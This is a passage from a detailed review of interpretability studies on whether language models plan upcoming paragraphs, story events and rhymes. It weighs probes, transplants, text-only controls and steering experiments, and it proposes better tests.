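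In all of these tasks, the model can look up what comes next in its input. The two-topic prompts name the second topic, the coding prompts list the operations, and the picture contains the panels, so we shouldn't expect the model to store a separate copy of this information. But the prompt for an ordinary essay may be only "write about student debt", which leaves the model to determine that a paragraph on defaults follows one on types of loan. That might happen at the break or gradually over the preceding paragraph, and we can't tell which from the 20 topic pairs. A better test would train an embedding map at several distances before each break, using the more varied answers that Pochinkov and colleagues collected from Llama.

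### From the next paragraph to the whole answer

If a model plans an essay in advance, the plan might be readable before the first word. Pochinkov and colleagues looked for one at the newline after the prompt, just before Llama 3.2 3B begins its answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarized each finished answer as an outline of at most five numbered points, with up to two short subpoints each. SONAR, the autoencoder from the paragraph experiment, turned the outline into an embedding. The researchers then trained a linear map, designed as before, to predict this embedding from the activations at the newline, and SONAR decoded the prediction into text.

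GPT-4o-mini again compared the results with the originals. In 61% of cases the decoded outline had at least a minor subject match, which in the rubric corresponds to a vaguely similar field, and in 54% at least a moderate one. Only 24% had even minimal overlap in detail, such as one shared concept. The paragraph map had reached a related subject in 76% of cases and basic shared details in 57%. (When the paper compares the two maps, it gives the second figure as 52%, which is the transplant's score.)

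In one printed example, the original outline is about student loans and covers rising college costs, types of loan, the consequences of debt, responsible borrowing and financial aid. The decoded version begins with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and "Increased Financial Liabilities", continues with second and third grade, inserts a "Privacy Policy", and then repeats "Increased Expenditure" more than ten times. It keeps the themes of education and money but does not follow the order of the original points. The output for an outline about Pacific waterfowl was better, keeping the birds, the region and the closing point about conservation, while the output for one about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis* was worse, becoming a list about dinosaurs.

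Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that either the 3B model does not plan at this scale or a linear map cannot decode the plan. They prefer the first explanation because the tests around the break suggested that the model prepares a paragraph only when it reaches it. But those tests used Gemma 2 9B, with prompts that already supplied the second topic, and they could have missed dormant information. They are therefore weak evidence about what Llama's activations contain at the start of an essay.

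The subject scores give a stronger reason to doubt the method. Llama's prompt contained the title and a rough list of topics, and the paragraphs it regenerated almost always stayed on the subject. Yet the outline map failed to identify even a vaguely similar field in 39% of cases. Because the method often fails to find the subject, which the model certainly has access to, its failure to find the third subpoint is weak evidence that no such plan exists. The newline may instead contain little about the subject because the model can still attend to the prompt. In that case the information would be missing from this token but present elsewhere in the model's activations.

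SONAR may be responsible for much of the failure, because an outline is a list of fragments whose meaning depends partly on their order. The paper reports how well SONAR reconstructs paragraphs after encoding and decoding, but not outlines. Its reference is a second outline of the same answer, which Gemma 3 27B wrote from the full text. This shows how much two good outlines differ, but not how much SONAR loses. Averaging is also likely to do more damage to outlines, because the map has to predict every point in a single vector and will blend the possibilities for each. Decoding the true outline embeddings would quickly show how much of the garbling comes from SONAR.

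Predicting the next paragraph is also far from predicting an outline of the whole answer. The 2024 paper suggested predicting later sections, and the Llama answers would make this easy because they have about ten paragraphs each. Researchers could train the existing map to predict the second or third paragraph after the break instead of the next one. The scores would show how quickly the information fades with distance, and SONAR would still decode the same type of text.

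Simpler properties of a whole answer, such as its length, can be readable at the start. In *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions about length, probes on the first generated token predicted the length of the response, mainly from around layer 10. The prompt may have stated the desired length, in which case the probe partly recovered an instruction. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before an answer. On some tasks, including common-sense questions, the states at the beginning of the chain did not precisely predict its length. A chain's length depends on how the reasoning goes, so the model may have no length to represent until it has worked through part of the problem. Probes for the exact words had the right token among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens,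 and did worse further ahead.

Broad categories may be the best targets for longer forecasts, because they don't require a decoder to reconstruct a text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the type of event at least four events ahead in stories by models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The probes clearly outperformed text-only predictors for the next event, but not for later ones.

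## Whether the preceding text alone predicts as much

The embedding map predicted the right subject for the paragraph on managing migraines, but the article had presumably been about migraines for several paragraphs, so a reader could have guessed the subject from the preceding text. A trained map could learn to predict it even if the activations at the break contained only a summary of that text.

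### What a text-only control compares

In a text-only control, researchers train two predictors of the same kind on the same examples and targets. One receives the activations at the break, and the other receives an embedding of the text up to the break. If the activations contain no more than a good summary of the text, the two should do about equally well on new examples.

The two predictors have to be closely matched. If the embedded text stopped a sentence early, the activations could predict better because they cover more text. If only one predictor were trained, what it learned about the corpus would look like information in the activations. The comparison of the embedding map to revealed tokens has this problem.

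Strictly speaking, the activations can never contain more information about the next paragraph than the text does. The model computes them from the text with fixed weights, so anyone who had both could compute them again. For the text x, the activations h and the next paragraph y, this means

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect predictor that received the text would therefore always do at least as well as one that received the activations. The control deliberately uses an imperfect one. A text embedding discards a lot, and a linear map can't do much computation, so a lead for the activations suggests that the model has already done some of the work of getting from the text to the next paragraph. How much the lead means depends on how good the embedding is.

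Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, estimate mutual information directly instead of training probes. They argue that a probe's loss also depends on the complexity and scale of its target, so it may not reflect the true amount of information. They compress groups of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes, then count how often each code for the text so far occurs together with each code for later output. The states before the output contained information about more distant tokens when a task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local syntax mattered.

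This method doesn't separate information about the earlier text from a forecast of the later text either. If an article is about migraines both before and after a break, the codes from the two sides will tend to occur together even if the model has planned nothing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the measure only for comparisons within one setting and don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

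Controls of this kind have weakened results elsewhere. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a question fell before or after a model's knowledge cutoff, but simple features of the question's text reached about 95% because the question usually mentioned a year. When the target was whether the model would answer correctly, hidden states added at most about three percentage points, within the noise.

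*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used hidden states to predict how sensitive a model is to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. It scored predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding hidden states to a combination of other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the gain's 95% interval was −0.001 to 0.137. The paper recommends such paired comparisons between trained predictors as the default, because they show whether reading the activations is worth the access it requires.

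### What the paragraph-break papers compared

Neither paragraph-break paper includes this control, since no predictor in either one receives an embedding of the preceding text. Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) use text embeddings only to score the outputs, and Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) use them for scoring and as the map's target.

The papers' baselines don't supply this comparison. The revealed-token baseline uses tokens from the paragraph that the methods are trying to recover, so it doesn't measure how well the earlier text predicts that paragraph. Regeneration uses the earlier text, but it processes that text with all the layers of the model under study and full access to every token. Its high similarity shows that the text determines much more about the next paragraph than either method extracts from the break. It doesn't show how well a linear map could predict the paragraph from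 the same text.

Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) argue that getting results from two different methods is some evidence that the information is not completely spurious. The agreement does make it unlikely that the plan is only an artifact of the embedding map. However, both methods could give these results if the activations held only a summary of the article so far. Transplanting that summary into an empty context would lead Llama to write more on the same subject, and the embedding map could learn what usually follows an article with that summary.

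Their experiment with tokens around the break is more informative. At the break, the transplant's output switched sharply from the first topic to the second, although the preceding text had hardly changed. A plain summary of the text so far would have kept both topics, or mostly the one Gemma had just spent a paragraph on, so the state at the break is oriented towards what comes next. But the prompt had named the second topic, and a text-only predictor trained on such prompts could quickly learn to pick it out at every break. The switch shows that Gemma had selected the second topic by then, but not that the topic was hard to predict from the text.

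### Predicting Llama's paragraphs without its activations

*Using Base LCMs to Monitor LLMs*, an informal write-up, provides the nearest substitute for a control at paragraph scale. One of its aims was to provide a baseline for methods without access to a model's activations. It uses Meta's design from *Large Concept Models* (2024), but each SONAR vector represents a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.

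The researchers used a million answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the main model in the 2025 paragraph-break paper. They turned each answer into a sequence of 20 vectors, one for the prompt and up to 19 for the paragraphs, and filled any remaining places with the embedding of "End of text." They trained several predictors on 998,000 sequences and tested them on 1,000.

The Large Concept Model predicted the paragraphs of Llama's answer from the prompt alone with an average cosine similarity of 0.53, and 0.78 for the first paragraph. Model size made little difference. The best version, with 24 layers, averaged 0.54, and a version 48 times smaller averaged 0.53. A fine-tuned Llama with one billion parameters reached 0.51.

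The researchers also had Llama 3.2 3B itself write the answers again, at a temperature of 1. Llama scored 0.91 on the first paragraph, higher than the Large Concept Model, probably because that paragraph is often a title from the prompt, which Llama can copy exactly. On later paragraphs the Large Concept Model generally scored higher. That doesn't show it had more information about what Llama would write, because, like the embedding map, it can gain from predicting something close to an average. Llama's score can also drop because a new sample doesn't line up with the original. If Llama adds one heading near the start, every later paragraph is compared with the wrong one.

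It's tempting to set the 0.53 beside the embedding map's 0.55 and conclude that the activations add almost nothing, but the two figures measure different things:

- The map's score compares decoded text using Qwen3 embeddings, while the Large Concept Model's score is in SONAR space. Unrelated paragraphs may be much more similar in one space than in the other, and without a score for unrelated paragraphs in SONAR space, the 0.53 has no zero point.
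- The 0.53 is an average over paragraphs up to 19 places after the prompt. The map predicts only the next paragraph, from a token that can attend to everything before it, which is an easier task.
- The 0.78 does concern the next paragraph, but in many cases that paragraph is a title named in the prompt.
- Llama wrote these answers at a temperature of 0, against 0.3 in the 2025 paper, and the Large Concept Model had about ten times as many answers to learn from as the map had paragraphs.

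The data may also contain errors. In one printed example, the prompt asks for a news article on climate change and ecosystems. The first paragraph fits, but the fifth is about the schism between the Eastern and Western churches. The model reasonably predicted a paragraph on climate change. Two answers seem to have been mixed up, either in the dataset or only in the write-up. If the dataset contains many such cases, the true scores are higher.

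The experiment shows that a predictor can do fairly well with the text alone. For a book on mapping where species live, its predicted second paragraph praises the book's "groundbreaking analysis of species mapping and distribution" and then repeats "species", "mapping" and "distribution" in almost every phrase. The embedding map's paragraph on migraines reads much the same way. Text that is on the right subject but has little content is therefore no evidence that a method has recovered a plan from activations.

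### A matched control on stories

Jung and colleagues ran the full control in October 2026, using stories instead of articles. They had four open models (OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B) write 500 stories each. The prompt was always "Write a long story", so no predictor could get the plot from it. This removes the largest problem with the paragraph experiments.

The researchers didn't try to recover the text of what came next. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, marked the main events in each finished story, 23,355 in all or about 12 per story. It gave each event one or more of three labels: internal, for a change in what a character thinks, feels or wants; social, for a change in a relationship; and world-state, for a change in the story's physical world. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and at least two of them accepted 92% of those events.

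At the last token of each event, Jung and colleagues recorded the activations and trained linear probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. Each model had 300 stories for training, 100 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 100 for testing. The text-only predictors used the same stories, targets and fitting procedure, but their input was an embedding of the story up to the same character, made with Google's gemini-embedding-2. One version embedded the whole text at once. The other split the text at the ends of events, embedded each piece and averaged the results.

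The score is average precision, which measures how well a predictor ranks the cases that have a label above those that don't. One sorts all cases by predicted probability, goes down the list, and at each case that truly has the label computes the share of correct cases so far. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a list of four cases has social events in first and third place, it is

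(1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83

A predictor that gives every case the same probability has an average precision equal to the label's overall frequency. Jung and colleagues take the mean over the three labels to get the macro average precision, which the table gives for the next event.

| Model | Constant guess | Whole text | Averaged pieces | Last three sentences | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
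| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.656 |

The activations outperformed both main text predictors in all four models. The lead over the better of the two was 0.041 for Qwen, 0.081 for Gemma and Mistral, and 0.090 for OLMo. Each lead was statistically significant. This is the clearest evidence so far that something about the next passage is easier to predict from a model's state at a boundary than from the preceding text.

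The text predictors achieved most of the probes' improvement over the constant guess. In OLMo, the probe improved on the constant guess by 0.229 and the better text predictor by 0.139, or 61% as much. The figures are 57% for Mistral, 71% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen. If Jung and colleagues had compared the probes only with the constant guess, all of the improvement would have looked like lookahead.

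Judging by the fourth column, a better text predictor could narrow the lead further. Jung and colleagues included an embedding of only the last three sentences as a supporting check. For three of the four models, it did better than both main text predictors, reducing the lead to 0.079 for OLMo, 0.034 for Qwen and 0.066 for Mistral. An embedding of a whole story probably gives too little weight to the latest events, which matter most for what happens next. Combining the last sentences with the whole text would be an obvious next step.

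The lead is unlikely to come only from predicting the next token. Events are 344 characters apart on average, so the next token often belongs to a linking passage. The layers Jung and colleagues selected were also well below the output, between about 31% and 60% of the way up the model.

The probes still did significantly better than a constant guess four events ahead in every model, and nine events ahead in Gemma. But from the second event onwards, they never significantly beat both text predictors. Two events ahead, their lead was between 0.008 and 0.027. By four events ahead, the better text predictor had overtaken the probes in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

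OLMo is a possible exception. Its lead stayed at about 0.027 from the second event to the fourth, and the 95% intervals barely included zero. Since Jung and colleagues corrected for 120 comparisons and had 100 test stories per model, they could easily have missed a real lead of that size. There is little sign of a lead in the other three models.

Jung and colleagues suggest that the story so far sets broad constraints that make some types of event more likely for a long time. For example, an unresolved quarrel makes a social event likely at some point, and a text embedding can represent the quarrel as well as the model's state can. Information about the next event is more specific, and it is easier to extract from the model's state than from a text embedding.

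They caution that the comparison covers only particular embeddings and linear predictors, and that a stronger text predictor might match the activations. All stories came from a single English prompt at a single temperature, and one proprietary model supplied the labels. The labels are also very coarse. Knowing that the next event will be social is much less informative than knowing a paragraph's subject, so the size of the lead may not carry over to predicting subjects.

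Another reason for caution would remain even with better embeddings. A language model with 32 billion parameters may represent the story so far better than an embedding model does. Its activations could then predict the next paragraph better than the embeddings do because they contain a better summary of the preceding text, even if they contain no forecast.

In an exploratory test, Jung and colleagues also tried to change the events. At every token OLMo wrote, they added the activation direction that their probe associated with an upcoming social event. At the second-highest strength they tested, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. The average number of social events per story rose from 3.6 to 4.6 with addition and fell to 1.4 with subtraction. The same method failed in Gemma, where strong steering in either direction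 made the text degenerate, even though Gemma's probe for social events had improved on a constant guess by more than OLMo's. Because the intervention acted throughout the story, it doesn't show that the state at the end of one event determines the next. Showing that would take an intervention at a single position, like those at line breaks in *Where's the Plan?*.

### A matched test at paragraph breaks

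Most of the materials for a text-only control at paragraph breaks already exist. Pochinkov and colleagues would need to embed the prompt and everything up to each break in Llama's answers, and train two more maps:

ŷ_text = W₁ e + b₁

ŷ_both = W₂ e + W₃ h + b₂

Here e is the embedding of the preceding text, h is the activations at the break, and ŷ is the predicted SONAR vector. The useful quantity is the additional share of variance that the activations explain in answers the maps have not seen:

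gain = R²_both − R²_text

This is more informative than comparing the two inputs directly, because the activations might be worse predictors than the text alone and still add information that the embedding lacks.

The text embedding should be as strong as possible. Jung and colleagues' results suggest combining an embedding of the whole text with one of the last few sentences. For articles, adding the prompt separately would also help, as would adding the paragraph's number, because introductions and conclusions are easy to predict from position. The activations have 73,728 numbers per break, far more than any text embedding, so the researchers should choose the penalty on large weights separately for each map. They should also keep all paragraphs from one answer on the same side of the split between training and test data, and resample whole answers when calculating uncertainty.

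Suppose the text-only map explained 21% of the variance and adding the activations raised this to 22%. A summary of the preceding text would then be enough to explain the embedding map's success. This would be evidence against an accessible forecast of the next paragraph at the break, although a forecast might still exist at other tokens or in a form that a linear map can't extract.

If the figure rose from 14% to 22%, the activations would clearly contribute something, but the gain could still come from the first-token leak. Researchers could test this by adding the model's next-token probabilities to the text-only map's inputs. If the gain disappeared, the only information in the activations that the map could use would be the next word and a summary of the past. If some gain remained, that would be evidence that the activations also hold information about the paragraph beyond its opening.

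Even if Llama's activations predict the next paragraph better than an embedding of the preceding text, the reason might only be that Llama represents the article better than the embedding model does. To test this, researchers could run another language model of similar size on the same text and train a map from its activations at the same break. If that map predicted Llama's next paragraph equally well, the gain would reflect what any capable language model can extract from the text. If Llama's own activations predicted it better, that would be the strongest result, since it would point to something specific to how Llama was about to continue. Some of that advantage could still come from Llama's general style, so the comparison should also score whether each map gets the subject right.

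The choice of paragraphs also matters, because when the prompt gives a title and a list of topics, the activations may add little to a good text embedding. With prompts that give only a broad subject, Llama would determine more of the content. Breaks where the subject changes would be particularly useful, because a summary of the last paragraph would mispredict the next one.

The transplant has no trained map to match, but a simpler check could show whether it recovers more than the article's general subject. Researchers could compare each transplanted paragraph with every paragraph of the original answer and count how often the true next one is the closest. If the transplant conveyed only the subject, its paragraph would resemble all of them about equally. If it mostly conveyed a summary of the preceding text, its paragraph would be closest to the one before the break. Llama's answers have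 about ten paragraphs each, so the true next paragraph would be the closest about one time in ten by chance. Running the same check on the text-only map's predictions would show how much of any success comes from the usual order of topics in an article.

On Jung and colleagues' stories, text predictors achieved 57% to 81% of the probes' improvement over a constant guess. If the same proportions held for the 22% of variance that the embedding map explains, the text alone would explain about 12% to 18% of the variance. This estimate is rough because average precision and explained variance are different scales. The real figure could well be higher, since the paragraph prompts reveal far more than "Write a long story" does.

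## Whether the model uses what can be read at a break

Suppose a decoder reads "loan defaults" from the activations at a paragraph break, and the model then writes a paragraph about loan defaults. The decoded information may have had no effect on the paragraph, because the model could have taken the topic from the prompt instead. The information influenced the paragraph if changing it would have changed the paragraph. Even that wouldn't show that the model computed it to help write the later text, because the model may have computed it only to predict the next word and then happened to use it later.

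An overseer who only wants a warning about the next paragraph can use information decoded from the activations at the break, even if the model doesn't use it. Editing those activations can prevent the paragraph only if the model relies on them.

### Why a successful transplant does not show reliance

A transplant shows that the activations at the break are enough to steer a model that has no other context, but not that the model relies on them when it also has the original text.

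To test whether the model uses the information at a break, researchers have to intervene there while leaving the original text in place. They can replace the break's activations with those from a different text, or stop later tokens from attending to the break. These tests can give different results if the topic is also available elsewhere. Replacing the activations then creates a conflict, and the model may follow either version. Blocking attention to the break may change nothing, because the model can still get the topic from the other place.

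### Information prepared for later and information left behind

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named two ways in which information useful for later text can end up at an earlier token. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something to predict the next token, and the same information happens to help with later tokens. If the model works out a paragraph's topic to predict its opening word, "Astrophysics", that topic would be a breadcrumb for the rest of the paragraph.

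Their example of pre-caching is an artificial task. A small transformer reads a series of random numbers, and at each step n it has to output either the current number or the sum

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))

A second input indicates which of the two the model should output. The sine of the current number isn't needed at the current step but may be needed in the next ten. Computing one sine per step is much easier than computing ten at once, so the model benefits from computing each sine before it is needed. Linear probes confirmed that the trained model computed each sine as soon as the number appeared.

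Wu and colleagues measured how much such preparation helps by removing the incentive for it. In ordinary training, an error at one token also adjusts the computations at the earlier tokens which that token attended to. In their "myopic" training, each error adjusts only the computation at its own token. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the model's error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

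The difference was much smaller in natural language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not attend to earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size leave mostly breadcrumbs. They also found that pre-caching was more important in larger models, testing models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

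Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Grammatical features developed well without pre-caching, but a feature that tracked how far the story had progressed depended on it more. They then deleted features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Features that mattered mostly for later tokens contributed less to linear predictions of the text up to five tokens ahead than features that mattered for the next token. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

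Neither study provides much evidence about paragraphs, because both trained their language models on stretches of 64 tokens. A model could hardly learn to prepare a paragraph's topic in advance when the training text often ended before the paragraph did. The Gemma test also provides little evidence about paragraphs, because of its five-token limit.

Rofin and colleagues describe a third possibility, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a computation that training developed for one position also runs at others, whether or not it is useful there. A model might represent an article's subject at a double newline only because it does so at most tokens.

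### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhymed verse allows a cleaner causal test than prose because the target is a single word several words after the line break, and anyone can check whether it rhymes. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

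The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to express the model's activations as a combination of millions of features that are easier to interpret. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written the second line. Suppressing them and inserting a feature for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

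The middle of the line changed as well. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison with a starving animal, which would have made no sense with "habit". This is better evidence of planning than the rhyme alone, since a model could write most of a line without a plan and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

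Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have tried to reproduce the result on open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. They collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "sing" or "light". For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of 85 lines per family and kept 20 for testing. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they added this vector to the residual stream at one token and one layer:

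s = 1.5 × (mean for "-ight" lines − mean for "-ing" lines)

After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering worked in all 23 models, and in most of them it produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

But these successes came from steering at the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so steering "wing" toward "light" is close to editing the prompt. A model that had no plan, and attended to that word only when producing the rhyme, would respond the same way. At the newline, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

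Maar and colleagues have evidence that the models prepare for the rhyme before they reach it. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the final word and the whole first line, and had the model supply a new final word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must already have made that rhyme more likely. This doesn't show that the models planned the rhyme at the line break, since they could have attended to the last word of the first line at every step of writing the second.

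Researchers traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B, the model used for the 2024 transplants. While the model writes the second line of a couplet, two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 attend to the first line's last word and the newline. In four couplets, copying only these two heads' outputs from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect at the point where the wording diverged. Both layers are among layers 25 to 35, where splicing two runs together had the largest effect on a paragraph's topic. The heads may be specific to rhyme, since they contributed little when the model answered questions, but this model evidently can retrieve information from a newline at that depth.

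Maar and colleagues report their most direct test of reliance in an appendix. They blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the newline, to the last word, or to both. The model still rhymed well when it lost either one, but failed when it lost both. The newline was therefore useful but not necessary. The wording of the second line prepared for the rhyme best when both were available, so the model seems to use both.

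### Overwriting the newline

*Where's the Plan?* tested probes on couplets, using ordinary text as a negative control. In ordinary text, the probes failed eight tokens ahead. The rhyming word in the couplets came about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline could predict it in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. These probes were also more accurate than probes at the next token, the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with scale, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 to 0.38 in the largest. In Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

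Nicole Ma and Nick Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two versions of a couplet's first line with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at the newline from one run into the other. In Gemma 3 27B, copying the activations at a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The last word controlled the rhyme before about layer 30, and the newline controlled it after that. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the newline.

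Ma and Rui also copied every layer at once, as in a paragraph transplant, except that the prompt and the first line stayed in place. This changed the rhyme in 67% of samples from Gemma 3 27B, but in at most 7% from any of the 13 other models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. So in the largest Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme could be read at the newline, but overwriting the activations there rarely changed it.

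The result for the 3-billion-parameter Llama is particularly relevant because the embedding map for paragraphs was trained on a model of that size. Overwriting the newline changed the rhyme in none of 100 samples, while overwriting the last word changed it in 87. Models may handle a paragraph's topic differently from a rhyme, but there is no reason to assume that this model relies on its activations at paragraph breaks just because a map can read the topic from them.

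### A stress test on small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main version, the prompt stopped just before the final rhyming word, and Jacopin inserted features for a different word, trying each position in turn. Inserting them at the newline had no effect in any model. The only position where it had an effect was at or next to the end of the prompt.

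A prompt that stops there leaves the models nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline and had them write the whole last line. On Gemma 2 2B, inserting a feature for "around" at the newline made "Around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but it had practically no effect on the rhyme at the end of the line. For example, "Around the town, she went about" still ended with the poem's original rhyme.

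Some of the lines that ended in the new rhyme only repeated the inserted word. With these included, the count rose from 21 to 38, which seemed to show a small effect. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained the word, the count fell from 17 to 0. It is easy to make the same mistake with paragraphs, where a single inserted word can make the text count as on topic.

In the last experiment, Jacopin worked with activations directly instead of using features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the final word of the third line, and replaced the newline's activations in one with those from the other at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, and the difference was not significant. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The newline's activations differed within each pair, so they contained some information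 about the last word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

### Why the rhyme studies seem to disagree

| Study | Intervention at the newline | Rhyme changed in | Little or no change in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Suppressing and inserting features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | – |
| Maar and colleagues | Adding an average difference | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | The other models, from 1B to 32B |
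| *Where's the Plan?* | Replacing the activations | Gemma 3 27B | Smaller Gemma 3 models, Qwen3 up to 32B, Llama 3 up to 70B |
| Jacopin | Inserting features; replacing the activations in Gemma 2 2B | – | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different models. No open model in the table clearly uses the newline in one study and clearly does not in another. Size explains only part of the pattern. No model below 9 billion parameters showed a pronounced effect, but Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and the larger Llama 3.1 70B does not.

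The claim that planning begins at 1 billion parameters also depends on the definition of planning. Maar and colleagues count steering at the last word as evidence of a plan, while the other two studies of open models look for a plan at the newline.

The interventions also differ in strength. Adding 1.5 times an average difference can push the activations further than any real text would, while replacing them with activations from another poem keeps them realistic. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time over a range of layers, compared with 63% for replacement at the best layer. Steering may therefore reveal a route the model can use but normally uses less. Ma and Rui raise a similar doubt about their own method, because the newline might affect the rhyme only when someone inserts new information there.

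The choice of features also matters. Anthropic's researchers started from a completed line and traced which features led to its last word. Jacopin had no tool for this, so he searched for features that push the output towards particular words. Such features tend to act on the next token, so the search could easily miss a plan stored in another form. Replacing the whole state avoids this problem, but only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for that test.

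Finally, a negative result may mean only that the model relied on a different source for the rhyme. All of these interventions leave the last word of the first line in place, so the newline indicates one rhyme and the word just before it indicates another. If the model gives more weight to the last word, overwriting the newline will have no effect, even if the newline normally contributes a little. To detect that contribution, researchers would also need to block attention to the last word, as Maar and colleagues did in Gemma 3 27B.

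### Double newlines in reasoning traces

Some evidence comes from ordinary double newlines in prose, which reasoning models often use to separate the steps of their chain of thought. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides these steps into execution (working on the problem), reflection (checking the work) and transition (trying a different approach). It labels them by keyword, so a step beginning with "Wait", for example, counts as reflection, and one beginning with "Alternatively" counts as transition.

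In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the activations at the double newlines formed separate groups for execution and for the other two kinds, most clearly in the deeper layers. Chen and colleagues then computed the difference between the averages,

S = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

and added it at one layer to every double newline as the model wrote. On 500 competition problems in mathematics, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 78.0%, and the average response shrank from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens. When they steered a larger model away from execution instead, its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 65.0%.

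These figures come from always taking the most likely token, and the gain in accuracy depended heavily on that choice. With random sampling, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 81.6%, though responses still became about a quarter shorter. The effect on length is therefore the more reliable sign that the intervention changed how the model reasoned.

It is unclear whether the labels describe the step before the break or the step after it. When Chen and colleagues present the groups, they say the double newline contains the information of the whole step and determines how the next one starts, which implies that the labelled step comes before the break. But when they define the steering vector, they call the double newline the first token of the step, which implies that the labelled step comes after. The groups show a forecast only if the labels describe the step after the break, and even then the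 forecast may be only of the next word, such as "Wait". Otherwise, the groups show only that the model represents what kind of step it has just written.

Adding the steering vector changed the steps that followed while the entire context stayed in place, so activations at a double newline can influence the text after it. But they may do so only by changing the next word. A vector based only on steps that opened with "Wait" or "Alternatively" gave the same 78.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems. Making such words less likely, without steering, raised accuracy to 76.6%, although the model then expressed more of its doubts in other words. Steering reduced the doubts expressed in other words.

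In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model choose only the first token of each reasoning step and a smaller model write the rest. The larger model supplied 2.9% of the text, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%. A change at a break can therefore redirect a whole step through its first token, even if no later token attends to the break.

To separate these routes, Maar and colleagues supplied the changed word by hand and checked whether the rest followed. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if 4 of 7 are lost, and steered it at the question mark towards the answer "1". The model then began with "Now there is" instead of "Now there are" in 93% of samples, and answered "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must have affected the number by some route other than the verb.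 However, steering worked unusually well on this question. Overall, it changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of samples.

### Testing reliance at a paragraph break

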